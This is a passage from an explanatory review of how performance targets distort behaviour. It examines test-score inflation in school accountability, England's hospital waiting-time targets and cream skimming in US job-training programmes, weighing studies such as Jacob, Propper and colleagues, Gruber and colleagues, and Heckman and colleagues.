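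The *Education Next* article reports a smaller contrast, with gains of about 7 points on basic questions and 4.3 to 5.5 points on complex ones. The gain on complex questions was about 0.4 times the gain on basic ones in the working paper, and 0.6 to 0.8 times in the article. On either set of figures, pupils probably got somewhat better at the harder material, and there is no sign that they got worse.

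The complex questions were on the Iowa test and counted towards the score like any others, so they were not an unmeasured part of the job. Teachers seem to have concentrated on arithmetic because it made up much of the test and was easier to teach, so an hour spent on it raised scores more.

Reading scores rose for a different reason. Pupils improved about equally on every type of reading question, but much more on those near the end of the test, gaining 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 on the last fifth. They apparently kept concentrating for longer, which would raise their scores without necessarily making them better readers. Jacob estimates that filling in blanks at random explains at most 10–15% of the gains on the Iowa test.

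### Science and social studies in Chicago

Chicago also tested science and social studies in some grades, but the results did not count for promotion or probation. If teachers took time from these subjects to prepare pupils for the tests that did count, the effect should appear in the science and social studies scores. The table gives Jacob's estimates for the fourth and eighth grades together.

| Subject | Did it count? | Change after the policy, in standard deviations |
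|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | +0.23 |
| Reading | Yes | +0.17 |
| Science | No | +0.08 |
| Social studies | No | +0.05 |

Maths and reading gained roughly two to four times as much as the other two subjects. Using simple averages, the transfer ratio is about 0.3. Critics of testing could cite this gap as evidence that science suffered, but supporters could respond that science scores still rose.

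These estimates do not firmly support either interpretation, because they compare pupils in 1996 with pupils one or two years later and have no control group. Teachers may also have cut science lessons while pupils' better reading helped them learn more from the remaining lessons. In that case, effort substitution would have occurred without any fall in the unrewarded output.

The results for weaker pupils look more like harm. In Chicago's higher-scoring schools, Jacob's estimates imply that pupils who had been in the bottom tenth nationally gained about 0.18 standard deviations in maths but nothing in science, and may have lost slightly in social studies. Stronger pupils in the same schools gained in all four subjects. This fits the incentives, since teachers had more reason to replace science with extra arithmetic for children at risk of repeating a year. The policy also led schools to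 place more pupils in special education, where their scores often did not count, but this explains only a small fraction of the gains in maths and reading.

### State tests and the national test

The usual audit test for American states is the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Its results have no consequences for pupils or teachers. Outside officials choose the schools, and people other than the class teacher give the test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover more of a subject than one pupil could in the time available.

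Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s, with rewards and penalties for schools. Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's reading score on the national test did not rise. Maths scores rose on both tests, but roughly four times as much on the state test. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

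Audit tests can also mislead when the mix of pupils counted in the average changes. Kentucky's average score on the national reading test rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But an analysis published by NCES, the federal education statistics agency, shows that the share of pupils left out of the average because of disabilities or limited English grew from 3.9% to 8.9% over the same period. Leaving out more of these pupils would probably have raised the average even if nobody had learned to read better.

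Gains on the Texas state test were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test, Klein and colleagues found a rise of 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. The transfer ratio, which is the national gain divided by the state gain, was therefore roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

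That ratio may be too favourable to Texas, because reading scores were rising across the country. Only white pupils in Texas improved more than their counterparts nationally, by 0.08. If Texan pupils would have matched the national gains without the state's testing policy, the ratio falls to about a quarter for white pupils and to zero or less for the others. Pupils of colour were also catching up with white pupils in reading on the state test, but not on the national test.

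Texas did better in fourth-grade maths. Its scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as a whole. Gains on the state test were larger still, but the comparison is inexact because they cover 1994 to 1998. Klein and colleagues worked at the research organisation RAND, where another team had praised Texas's national results earlier the same year. The two reports addressed different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as seemingly contradictory. Texas could do well on the national test compared with states with a similar mix of pupils, even if its state test exaggerated its progress.

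Score gains can differ between two tests partly because the tests cover different skills and use different formats. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states and then compared the Texas and national tests question by question. Differences in skills and format explained why fourth-graders had improved more on the state test, but not the trend for eighth-graders. Fourth-grade teachers may therefore have taught the skills on the state test well, but treating a gain in those skills as a gain in the whole subject overstates what students learned.

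New York's results show why it is better to compare average scores than pass rates. The share of eighth-graders who met the state's standard in maths rose from 54% in 2006 to 80% in 2009, while the state's average on the national test barely moved. New York then raised its pass marks, and in 2010 the share fell to about 55%. A pass rate can rise because the test has become easier to pass, or because many pupils just below the mark have improved a little. It also doesn't show how pupils far from the mark are doing.

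### Lax security as a rival explanation

Richard Phelps, who founded the *Nonpartisan Education Review*, thinks researchers have blamed high stakes for score inflation caused by poor test security. In the late 1980s, John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, discovered that every state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps points out that all but one of the tests behind these scores carried no formal consequences. But schools gave the tests themselves, could reuse the same questions for years and sometimes let teachers see them beforehand. In *What Causes Test-score Inflation?* (2016), he calls lax security the "necessary and sufficient condition" for inflation.

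Cannell's data show that inflation can happen without formal stakes, since a superintendent who wants good publicity has enough reason to raise scores. Phelps's own analysis gives less support to the claim about security. In a regression covering 20 states, tighter security had no significant relationship with inflation, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the one the claim predicts. Phelps accepts that the regression is a poor test of the claim, because most states ran several tests and may have described the security of a different one. States with high-stakes tests had less inflation, but this result was only marginally significant and concerns scores on those states' ordinary commercial tests, most of which didn't have high stakes.

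The parallel form in the 1991 study is better evidence. If pupils had memorised leaked answers, they should have done worse on new questions of the same kind. They did about as well as before, and their scores fell only when the researchers gave them a different test. The pupils had taken the official test a few weeks earlier, which could have hidden some of the drop, so this does not rule out leaks altogether. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, which left room for cheating, but the questions were new every year. In Chicago, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that cheating by teachers increased under the new policy but explained only a tiny part of the rise in scores.

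Phelps further complains that the 1991 study does not say which district or tests it used or what the stakes were, so nobody can repeat it. The criticism is fair, and it is one reason to give more weight to the evidence from Texas and Chicago. Phelps also asks why anyone should expect two different tests to give the same result. They need not, but that does not explain why the district's pupils did so much worse on the researchers' own test even after that test had been calibrated elsewhere.

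Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. A review of commercial courses for the SAT, the American college entrance test, found gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on maths, which Phelps calls "virtually nothing". But the maths gain is about half of what Chicago gained in maths over several years. Short courses are also weak evidence of what happens when a teacher spends most of the year on the topics the test covers.

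Phelps is more convincing when warning that a low-stakes test is not automatically trustworthy. A district that gives and scores its own test can inflate the results whatever the stakes. As Phelps recognises, the national assessment avoids this problem because outsiders run it and nobody can trace the results to a particular school. The objection therefore does not undermine the comparisons for Kentucky and Texas.

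Some evidence suggests that high-stakes exams also improve scores on low-stakes tests. The economist John Bishop found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation exams do better on low-stakes tests years before they graduate, and that the advantage is larger at 13 than at 9. But places that choose to have such exams may differ in other ways. In a review of earlier work, Jacob notes that studies with better controls for pupils' previous achievement find no effect from graduation exams.

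### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Random assignment removes the doubts about earlier trends and differences between places. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya, half of them chosen by lottery for a two-year prize scheme. Teachers in schools with high or improving exam scores won prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) report a trial in Andhra Pradesh, India, where 200 government schools could earn bonuses for their teachers and another 100 served as controls. The bonuses depended on pupils' improvement in maths and language, and averaged about 3% of a teacher's annual pay.

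| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exams | Scores rose while the scheme ran | Maths +0.27 and language +0.17 standard deviations after two years |
| Check on the gains | No improvement on exams without prizes | Science +0.11 and social studies +0.18, neither of which earned a bonus |
| What teachers did | More exam-preparation sessions, with no change in attendance or homework | More homework, extra classes and practice tests, with no change in attendance |

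The transfer ratio was about zero in Kenya and about two-thirds in India. The Kenyan gains on the rewarded exams disappeared after the scheme ended. The size of the reward is unlikely to explain the difference in transfer, because the Kenyan prizes were worth about 2–4% of a year's salary, similar to the Indian bonuses.

The Kenyan ratio suggests that pupils learned little extra, because it compares exams in the same subjects. The Indian ratio compares different subjects, so it is weaker evidence of whether pupils learned more maths and language. Better evidence comes from the Indian tests themselves, which included conceptual questions that pupils could not answer by repeating textbook exercises. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both these and the routine questions.

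Teachers therefore had less to gain from drilling a few standard questions for the Indian tests. Indian pupils also still had a lot of basic reading and arithmetic to learn, which would help them in science and social studies too. Either could explain why the bonuses worked better in India, but the trials differed in too many other respects to show which mattered more. Teachers in both countries responded partly with practice tests, so an increase in test preparation alone doesn't show whether a school's pupils are learning.

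## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

A hospital's waiting time is closer to what the public wants than a test score. Patients want to be seen sooner, so a hospital that really shortens its waits has helped them, whatever its motives. It is less clear what other care the same doctors, nurses and beds could have provided. England is a good place to study this because in the early 2000s managers in its National Health Service (NHS) could lose their jobs over long waits, while the rest of the United Kingdom had no such regime.

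### Star ratings

From 2001, the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each English hospital trust (one or more hospitals under a single management). The rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, and waiting times were among a handful of "key targets" (Bevan and Hood, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, 2006). Senior managers of trusts that did badly could be sacked, while those who did well got more freedom from central control and could keep certain surpluses (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, 2007). Bevan and Hood call the regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet factory planning.

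The government announced the limits years ahead and tightened them in steps. Nobody was supposed to wait more than 18 months for a non-emergency admission by the end of March 2001, or more than six months by December 2005. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or send home a growing share of patients within four hours of arrival, and the required share reached 98% at the end of 2004.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had run their own health services since 1999, did not copy the regime. Scotland kept a 12-month limit, with exceptions for conditions of "low clinical priority". It did not publish each hospital's waiting times, and in 2002 progress on waiting times was one of more than 60 indicators in its annual performance reviews.

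### The fall in waiting times

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an English emergency department. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people came in. By the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

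England and Scotland compiled their published waiting-time figures differently, so Propper and colleagues also used unpublished records. The size of the effect varied by source, but every source showed long waits falling in England relative to Scotland. The proportion of patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20%, and the proportion waiting more than 12 months by closer to 60%. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, where hospitals had faced much the same policies until 2001. An earlier version of that study also found that the English targets shortened waits.

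The emergency department figures are less certain. In 2004–05 the official share of patients dealt with within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were dealt with that quickly. The survey figure had risen eight percentage points from 69% two years earlier, while the official figure had risen 19 points since 2002. Dividing the survey gain by the official gain gives a transfer ratio of about 0.4. This ratio is rough because the dates do not quite match and patients may misremember how long they spent there. Still, both sources show a real improvement.

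The official measure of waits for admission also left out part of the wait. It started when a specialist decided to admit the patient, so the earlier wait for tests and appointments did not count. The blog Healthcare Economist, in *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), quotes a study by Marques and colleagues that followed patients between 2006 and 2009, when the limit was falling from six months towards 18 weeks. Official waits dropped sharply, but the total time patients spent waiting for hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in the "work-up" before they joined the list. For those years, the transfer ratio from the official wait to the whole wait was about zero. The same could have happened in the earlier period, since the comparisons with Scotland also count waits only from the decision to admit.

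### Appointments, ambulances and operations

The most serious documented harm happened in the eye clinic of a major hospital, where a target limited how long new patients could wait for a first appointment. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to a parliamentary committee's 2003 report, which Bevan and Hood cite, clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The real number was probably higher.

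A clinic can see only so many people in a day, so an appointment given to a new patient is one that a returning patient cannot have. Seeing new patients and seeing returning ones are therefore near-perfect substitutes, like the builder's hours in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. The evidence for this hospital is fairly strong because staff recorded the harm for each patient. But some of the 25 patients might have lost their sight even with prompt appointments, and nobody knows how many other clinics did the same.

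Government inspectors found that some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. The inspectors' report is good evidence that this happened, but poor evidence of its scale. An ambulance waiting to unload cannot answer another call. Bevan and Hood cite one fatal case but give no figures for how common the queues were or how much longer other callers waited.

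The evidence on cancelled operations comes from surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, which reported that hospitals widely cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period in which their emergency department's performance counted. But last-minute cancellations were already common before the star ratings. In the year to September 1999, hospitals cancelled 57,000 patients' operations at the last minute for non-medical reasons, according to HSJ, a health service trade magazine. The surveys do not show how many more cancellations the target caused.

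Other examples are closer to anecdote. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that because family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, people often could not book further ahead. Emergency patients were supposed to reach a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Some trusts altered their records, changing ambulance response times or taking patients off waiting lists.

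Nobody audited the figures systematically, so most of these cases were discovered by chance or through inquiries into something else. Bevan and Hood therefore say they do not know how much of the improvement was genuine, or how much other care suffered as a result. They also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. That is a good reason not to treat the stars as a measure of the whole hospital, but it does not show that the targets made intensive care worse.

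### England compared with Scotland

A policy can cause harm in scattered cases and still do more good than harm overall. In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for harm across England. They took the change in each outcome between the late 1990s and 2000–04 and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
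|---|---|
| Average wait for a non-emergency admission | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile, longer than nine in ten patients waited | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack patients | 2.1 percentage points lower |

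Hospitals therefore shortened their lists largely by treating more people. Patients who would have been admitted quickly anyway waited about a day longer, which is a small increase compared with the 55 days cut from the longest waits, unless the extra day fell on urgent cases. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks did fall slightly in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had started to diverge before the targets began. Emergency admissions did not fall, but this is weak evidence that urgent care was unaffected, because hospitals have little control over how many emergencies arrive.

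Heart attack patients do not join a waiting list, so some other change in England is a more likely explanation for their improved survival than the waiting-list targets. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals and found that those with more patients about to breach a limit admitted more people, but their death rates were no higher or lower. The safest conclusion is that the targets did not measurably raise deaths among the patients hospitals treated.

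Measures based on admissions and deaths leave out some of the people most likely to suffer. Hospitals under pressure suspended or removed more patients from their waiting lists, and Propper and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients may have been worse off. The measures would also miss the eye clinic's patients, because going blind between check-ups is not recorded as an admission or a death.

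Propper and colleagues offer several reasons why a harsh target might do so little visible damage. Almost everyone agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have treated the target as a shared mission and worked harder. The government announced the limits well in advance, giving hospitals time to reorganise instead of relying on short-term fixes. England also had more money to spend, although controlling for spending and staffing did not reduce the estimated fall in waits.

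Kelman and Friedman looked for distortions caused by the four-hour target and found none, which supports the same conclusion. Their result is evidence against widespread distortions, but a study of many hospitals can easily miss rare and serious harm in a few.

### The four-hour target and deaths

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) provides the strongest evidence in favour of a target. It studnies 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the star ratings had ended and the target had been lowered to 95%, but hospitals still had strong reasons to meet it. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for every late patient, compared with the average of $140 it received for treating a patient.

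Gruber and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied everywhere in England and there were no good records from before it began. Instead, they used the large spike in the number of patients leaving the department just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients who left before three hours or after 400 minutes, when the target should have made little difference, and extended it across the gap to estimate when patients would have left without the target. The number of patients above the curve before four hours matches the number missing below it afterwards, because these are the same patients, whom staff moved through more quickly.

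On this estimate, the target cut the average stay of patients in the affected range by 21 minutes. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner on average. Across all patients, including those the target did not affect, the average reduction was only seven minutes.

The effect on deaths is harder to estimate because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them into the fourth hour would raise that group's death rate even if the target had no effect on anyone's health. As an invented example, suppose that without the target, 2.5% of patients who leave in the fourth hour would die within 30 days, compared with 4% of those who stay longer. If the sicker patients moved forward make up a quarter of the fourth-hour group, its death rate should rise to about 2.9%. If the actual rate is still 2.5%, the target has apparently prevented about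 four deaths per thousand patients in that group.

Gruber and colleagues made this calculation with the real data and found about that many fewer deaths within 30 days, a reduction of 14%. After a year the reduction was 3.1%, partly because total deaths were much higher by then. They estimate that the target prevented 17,800 deaths within 30 days in 2012–13. The published version (Gruber and colleagues, 2023) reports the same 14% reduction.

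The target also changed medical decisions. Doctors ordered slightly more tests and admitted 4.6 percentage points more of the affected patients, a rise of 12%. These extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many of them probably served only to end the measured wait. They raised the cost of patients' care over 30 days by about 5%. The admissions data alone would have been good evidence of gaming, but would not have shown the fall in deaths.

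The method would exaggerate how much of that fall is due to shorter waits if staff moved healthier patients forward and left the sickest until after four hours. Gruber and colleagues checked patients' age, arrival by ambulance and predicted risk of death, and found no sign of this. The patients staff moved forward had slightly worse medical histories than the rest, which would make the estimate too low. Staff also had few patients to choose from, because typically only three or four in a department were approaching the limit at once.

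These checks are reassuring but limited. The characteristics used to predict risk explain only 6% of the variation in who dies, and a doctor can see much more than a patient's age and medical history. A 14% reduction in deaths is also surprisingly large for an average saving of 21 minutes, even though some patients saved an hour.

A second possibility is that the extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, saved lives. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing groups of patients. For the most serious diagnoses, the target shortened waits more and prevented more deaths than for other diagnoses, but it caused no more extra admissions. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and its effect on deaths was similar. Deaths fell for strokes and for heart and lung conditions, where quick treatment matters, but not for cancers,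 where an hour should make little difference.

This is good evidence that speed was the main cause of the fall in deaths, though it isn't proof, as Gruber and colleagues acknowledge. Using the differences between diagnoses, they calculate that the time saved would account for roughly half to three-quarters of the fall. The 2019 paper is inconsistent about the units in this calculation, so the estimate is only a rough guide. The extra tests could explain some of the rest.

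The estimate also leaves out anyone the target harmed outside the department. The records start timing when a patient comes through the door, so they omit time spent in an ambulance outside. If an extra admission took a bed from someone due for an operation, the effect on that person's health would not be counted. The 14% fall in deaths among the affected emergency patients is therefore not the target's net effect on overall health, although the harm elsewhere would have to be very large to cancel out the thousands of lives saved.

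### Emergency departments in 2026

England last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. The government kept the standard but set easier interim targets from 2023, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report on accident and emergency (A&E) departments by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The target for March 2026 was 78%, and hospitals reached 77.1%. The next target is a yearly average of 85% by 2028–29.

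| | Earlier | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients dealt with within four hours | 95.7% in 2013–14, 70.8% in 2022–23 | 74.9% |
| Patients who spent 12 hours or more in A&E | About 3% before the pandemic | About 10% |
| A&E patients who needed a hospital bed | 3.7 million in 2011–12 | 4.8 million |
| General and acute beds | About 106,000 in 2011–12 | About 103,000 |
| Share of beds occupied | 87% in 2011–12 | 92% |

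The four-hour figure has improved slowly since 2022–23, while the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more is over three times what it was before the pandemic. On the National Audit Office's figures, about one of the four percentage points gained came from a growing share of visits going to urgent treatment centres rather than major departments. These centres handle minor injuries and illnesses, and deal with nearly everyone within four hours. In major departments, only 60.9% of patients left within four hours.

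Very long waits may increase patients' risk of dying. The National Audit Office cites an official analysis in which people who spent 12 hours or more in A&E were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spent two hours. Sicker patients often stay longer, so the wait probably explains only part of that difference.

The four-hour target could have contributed to the very long waits. Once a patient has been in the department for more than four hours, keeping them longer does not make the official figure any worse. A manager who cares only about the figure would send the next free doctor to someone at three and a half hours and leave the person at eight hours to wait. Gruber and colleagues found a related pattern in 2011–13, when some new arrivals waited longer if several other patients were close to four hours. The government did not set a numerical limit on 12-hour waits until 2025,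 when it asked hospitals to keep them to 10% of visits.

But the timing suggests that the target was not the main cause. It had been in place since 2004, and 12-hour waits were still fairly rare just before the pandemic. They became much more common after 2020, when hospitals were falling far short of 95% and the government was about to ease the pressure on them.

A shortage of beds is a better explanation. In England, 92% of beds are occupied, which leaves about 8,000 free at any time, compared with nearly 14,000 in 2011–12. Over a million more A&E patients a year now need one. When no bed is free, patients whom doctors have decided to admit must wait in the emergency department or a corridor. In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients waited in A&E corridors in any 24-hour period. Nuffield Trust research, reported in Healthcare Management's *Over-80s face longest A&E waits for hospital beds,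 report finds*, found that among patients who needed a ward bed, 43% of those over 80 waited more than 12 hours, compared with 19% of those aged 21 to 30.

Between March 2021 and March 2025, the number of hospital doctors rose by 34% and the number of nurses by 23%, yet visits lasting over four hours increased from five million in 2021–22 to seven million in 2025–26. NHS England, which runs the service, estimates from past patterns that performance might return to 95% with 115,000 to 120,000 beds, which is 12,000 to 17,000 more than it has.

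Patients who are well enough to leave occupy about as many beds as that. In April 2026 they spent 408,350 days in hospital beds, or about 13,600 beds a day, waiting for social care, transport, a prescription or something else non-medical. Discharging people promptly might therefore help as much as building wards. New beds can also fill up quickly. *Road to Recovery* (2025), a briefing by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, notes that hospitals added 1,816 beds between 2023 and 2024 but the share occupied still rose slightly.

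In 2025–26, the share of patients dealt with within four hours ranged from 44% to 92% across major departments under the same target, so a national shortage cannot be the whole explanation either. The National Audit Office found that good leadership and systems for tracking patients through the whole hospital helped. It also found that NHS England measures how long people spend in A&E but has no routine national data on how well they progress after admission. Until 2020, hospitals had to report why each delayed patient was still in hospital. They now give reasons only for patients who have been there for at least seven days.

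## Selecting easy clients in job-training programs

Unlike an English emergency department, which has to see everyone who arrives, a job-training centre with more applicants than places can choose whom to train. If its income depends on how many trainees find work, it can earn more by choosing people who would have found work anyway. Economists use the term cream skimming for picking clients who will score well on the measure instead of those who would gain most. Surgeons face a similar temptation when their patients' death rates are published, but American job training is one of the most closely studied cases.

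### How training centres earned awards

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) created a programme that was for years the largest federal training programme for poor Americans. More than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidised on-the-job training in private firms and job-search help. The law required them to serve people who could benefit from training and were most in need of it, but the people most in need are not necessarily those who would benefit. Barnow and Smith (2004) point out in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* that the law also defined the basic measures of success as the increases in employment and earnings and the reductions in welfare dependency that resulted from the programme.

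The effect of training on earnings is much harder to measure than earnings themselves, because nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without training. A randomised trial can estimate the effect, but the one at 16 JTPA centres took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate (Courty and Marschke, 2003, in *Making Government Accountable*). The Department of Labor therefore settled for figures it could get quickly, including the share of trainees employed on the day they left the programme, their hourly wage on that day, and their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later.

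Centres that beat their targets received extra money. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) puts the possible award at up to 20 to 30% of a centre's regular budget. Most awards were smaller. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports an average of 7% of the budget in 1987, although one centre received 57%. Little of the money seems to have gone to staff bonuses, but managers wanted larger budgets and local politicians liked to boast about the awards.

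Suppose a centre has one place left and two applicants. Ann has an 80% chance of finding work without training and an 85% chance with it. Training would raise Bill's chance from 20% to 50%. Bill would gain 30 percentage points and Ann only 5, but the centre is much more likely to record a success if it takes Ann.

Adjusting the targets can weaken this incentive. The Department of Labor gave states a formula that allowed for local economic conditions and the characteristics of each centre's trainees. If the formula accounted for the fact that people like Bill find work only half the time, the centre would lose nothing by taking him. But a caseworker who has met both applicants may notice differences between them that the formula leaves out.

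Cream skimming is also not always wasteful. If training raised everyone's chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points, total employment would be the same whether the centre took Ann or Bill. If training helped the most employable people most, taking Ann would be efficient, though perhaps not fair.

### Whether centres chose easy clients

Heckman and colleagues review several attempts to find out whether centres selected easy clients. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) compared people who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987 with a survey sample of people eligible for the programme. They estimated that if eligible people had enrolled at random, 61.6% of trainees would have found jobs instead of 70.7%. The difference is moderate, and it may not all be due to the centres' choices. Some eligible people had steady, low-paid jobs and little reason to apply, and others had never heard of the programme.

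Heckman and Smith (1995) tried to separate these causes using data from four centres. They traced how people became eligible, heard about the programme, applied and were accepted, and enrolled. Many people with fewer than ten years of schooling never applied because they did not know the programme existed. Those who did know were still less likely than others to apply and be accepted, and those accepted were less likely to enrol. Staff had the most influence over this last step, where black applicants, people from poorer families, and people without a high-school education or recent work were less likely than others to enrol. This looks like cream skimming, although some may have chosen not to enrol.

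Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to accept the applicants with the lowest predicted earnings over the next 18 months, even though this would hurt the centre's performance figures. They also predicted how much each applicant would gain from training over a lifetime, and found only weak evidence that caseworkers favoured those who would gain more. They concluded that the caseworkers preferred to help the most disadvantaged.

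The awards may have made that preference easy to follow, because the money went to the centre and a caseworker who took a difficult client lost little personally. The centre in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, passed the pressure on to its training providers by writing performance targets into their contracts. It set these targets well above its own, in case some providers fell short. Carolyn Heinrich found that a provider's past record on cost per placement was the most important factor in whether it won another contract, and that staff strongly emphasised placing many people at low cost. Corpus Christi and Cook County are only two of more than 600 centres, but they show that the same federal measures could lead to very different behaviour.

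### What the randomised trial found

The trial at 16 centres let researchers study whether selection did any damage. After a centre had accepted applicants, a lottery decided who could enter the programme and who had to stay out for 18 months. The two groups were alike on average, so the earnings of those kept out show what similar people would have earned without access to training. Researchers could therefore estimate the gain from access, which the centres' figures alone could not show. They could do this for any group defined before the lottery, such as women on welfare, and compare the gain with that group's scores on the official measures.

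Even a randomised trial cannot show how much any one person gained, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. Heckman and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first was to assume that training does not change people's ranking, so that someone in the middle of the earnings distribution with training would also have been in the middle without it. They could then estimate the gain at each percentile by subtracting the control group's earnings from the treatment group's.

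For women, training produced no earnings gain over 18 months in the bottom fifth, who earned nothing with or without it. The gain was around $800 between the 20th and 90th percentiles, and larger above that. The pattern for men was less regular, but the gain did not rise steadily with earnings either. On these estimates, a centre that passed over moderately employable women for more employable ones would have changed the total earnings gain very little, but serving only the bottom fifth would have greatly reduced it.

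The second approach, which needed no assumption about ranking, compared the gains of groups that differed in schooling, work history or welfare receipt, all of which help predict earnings. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained about $3,600 while other women lost about $900, so favouring the more employable women would have been wasteful. Among men, those who already had jobs gained about $2,800 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force lost about $2,200, so favouring the more employable men would have helped. Most of the other differences were not statistically reliable.

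Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming caused only modest gains or losses in efficiency. This is a reasonable summary of the overall pattern, but the evidence for it is not firm. Some differences between groups are large, and most estimates are too imprecise to rule out large effects. In a later chapter, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) acknowledge that the group comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. They add that caseworkers rarely learned how former trainees were doing years later, so they were unlikely to know more than the researchers about who would gain most.

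They also tested the measures themselves by dividing the men and women in the trial into 43 overlapping groups and checking whether groups with better scores soon after training also gained more from it. The table shows how the estimated gain in earnings over 30 months changed with each measure.

| Difference between groups in the short-run measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, $1 higher | −$1,730 | −$1,406 |
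| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks, $10 higher | −$121 | −$208 |
| Employment rate on leaving, 10 points higher | −$207 | +$367 |
| Employment rate after 13 weeks, 10 points higher | −$187 | +$1,872 |

Six of the eight relationships go in the wrong direction, but none of the eight is statistically significant at the 5% level. The men's employment rate after 13 weeks, the most encouraging measure, comes close to significance. The researchers ran the same analysis for earnings over 18 months and for employment, bringing the total to 32 comparisons. No measure accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in gains between groups, and most accounted for less than 5%. The only significant relationship was negative, and one such result in 32 could easily be chance. The evidence that the measures were nearly useless as a guide to gains is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they pointed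 in the wrong direction.

Training itself can cause this mismatch, since someone whose course encourages them to go on to further education may earn less in the next few months but more in later years. Waiting 13 weeks to measure outcomes did not solve the problem, and the later measures usually predicted gains even less well than those taken on the day trainees left.

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies, of which four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. One of the four, by Burghardt and Schochet, looked at the Job Corps, a federal training programme for young people. Centres ranked in the top third for three years running did not produce systematically larger gains than centres in the bottom third. This result is particularly useful because it compares whole centres, which the rankings were supposed to judge. The study most favourable to short-run measures covered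 a programme that trained welfare recipients only as home health aides. Such measures may work better when everyone gets the same training for the same kind of job, because there is less variation for them to miss.

### Why the choice of measure matters more than selection

A government can limit cream skimming by assigning clients to centres at random or forbidding centres to turn people away. But if the centres' scores had almost nothing to do with how much they helped their trainees, awards would still go largely to the wrong centres, and staff who responded to the awards would have little reason to make training more useful.

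A poor measure can also distort what happens to clients after they enrol. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example with two groups and two services.

| | Classroom training | Help with job search |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Gain 100, score 20 | Gain 40, score 40 |
| Group B | Gain 30, score 10 | Gain 40, score 40 |

A centre trying to do the most good would send group A to classroom training and group B to job search. If awards depend on the score, the centre will send both groups to job search, and group A's gain will fall from 100 to 40. But both groups will then have the same score and gain, so a researcher who studies the centre afterwards will see no sign of the loss. The trial had this limitation because the centres were already competing for awards when it took place. Its finding of small efficiency losses therefore applies only to the choice of clients, not to the choice of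 services.

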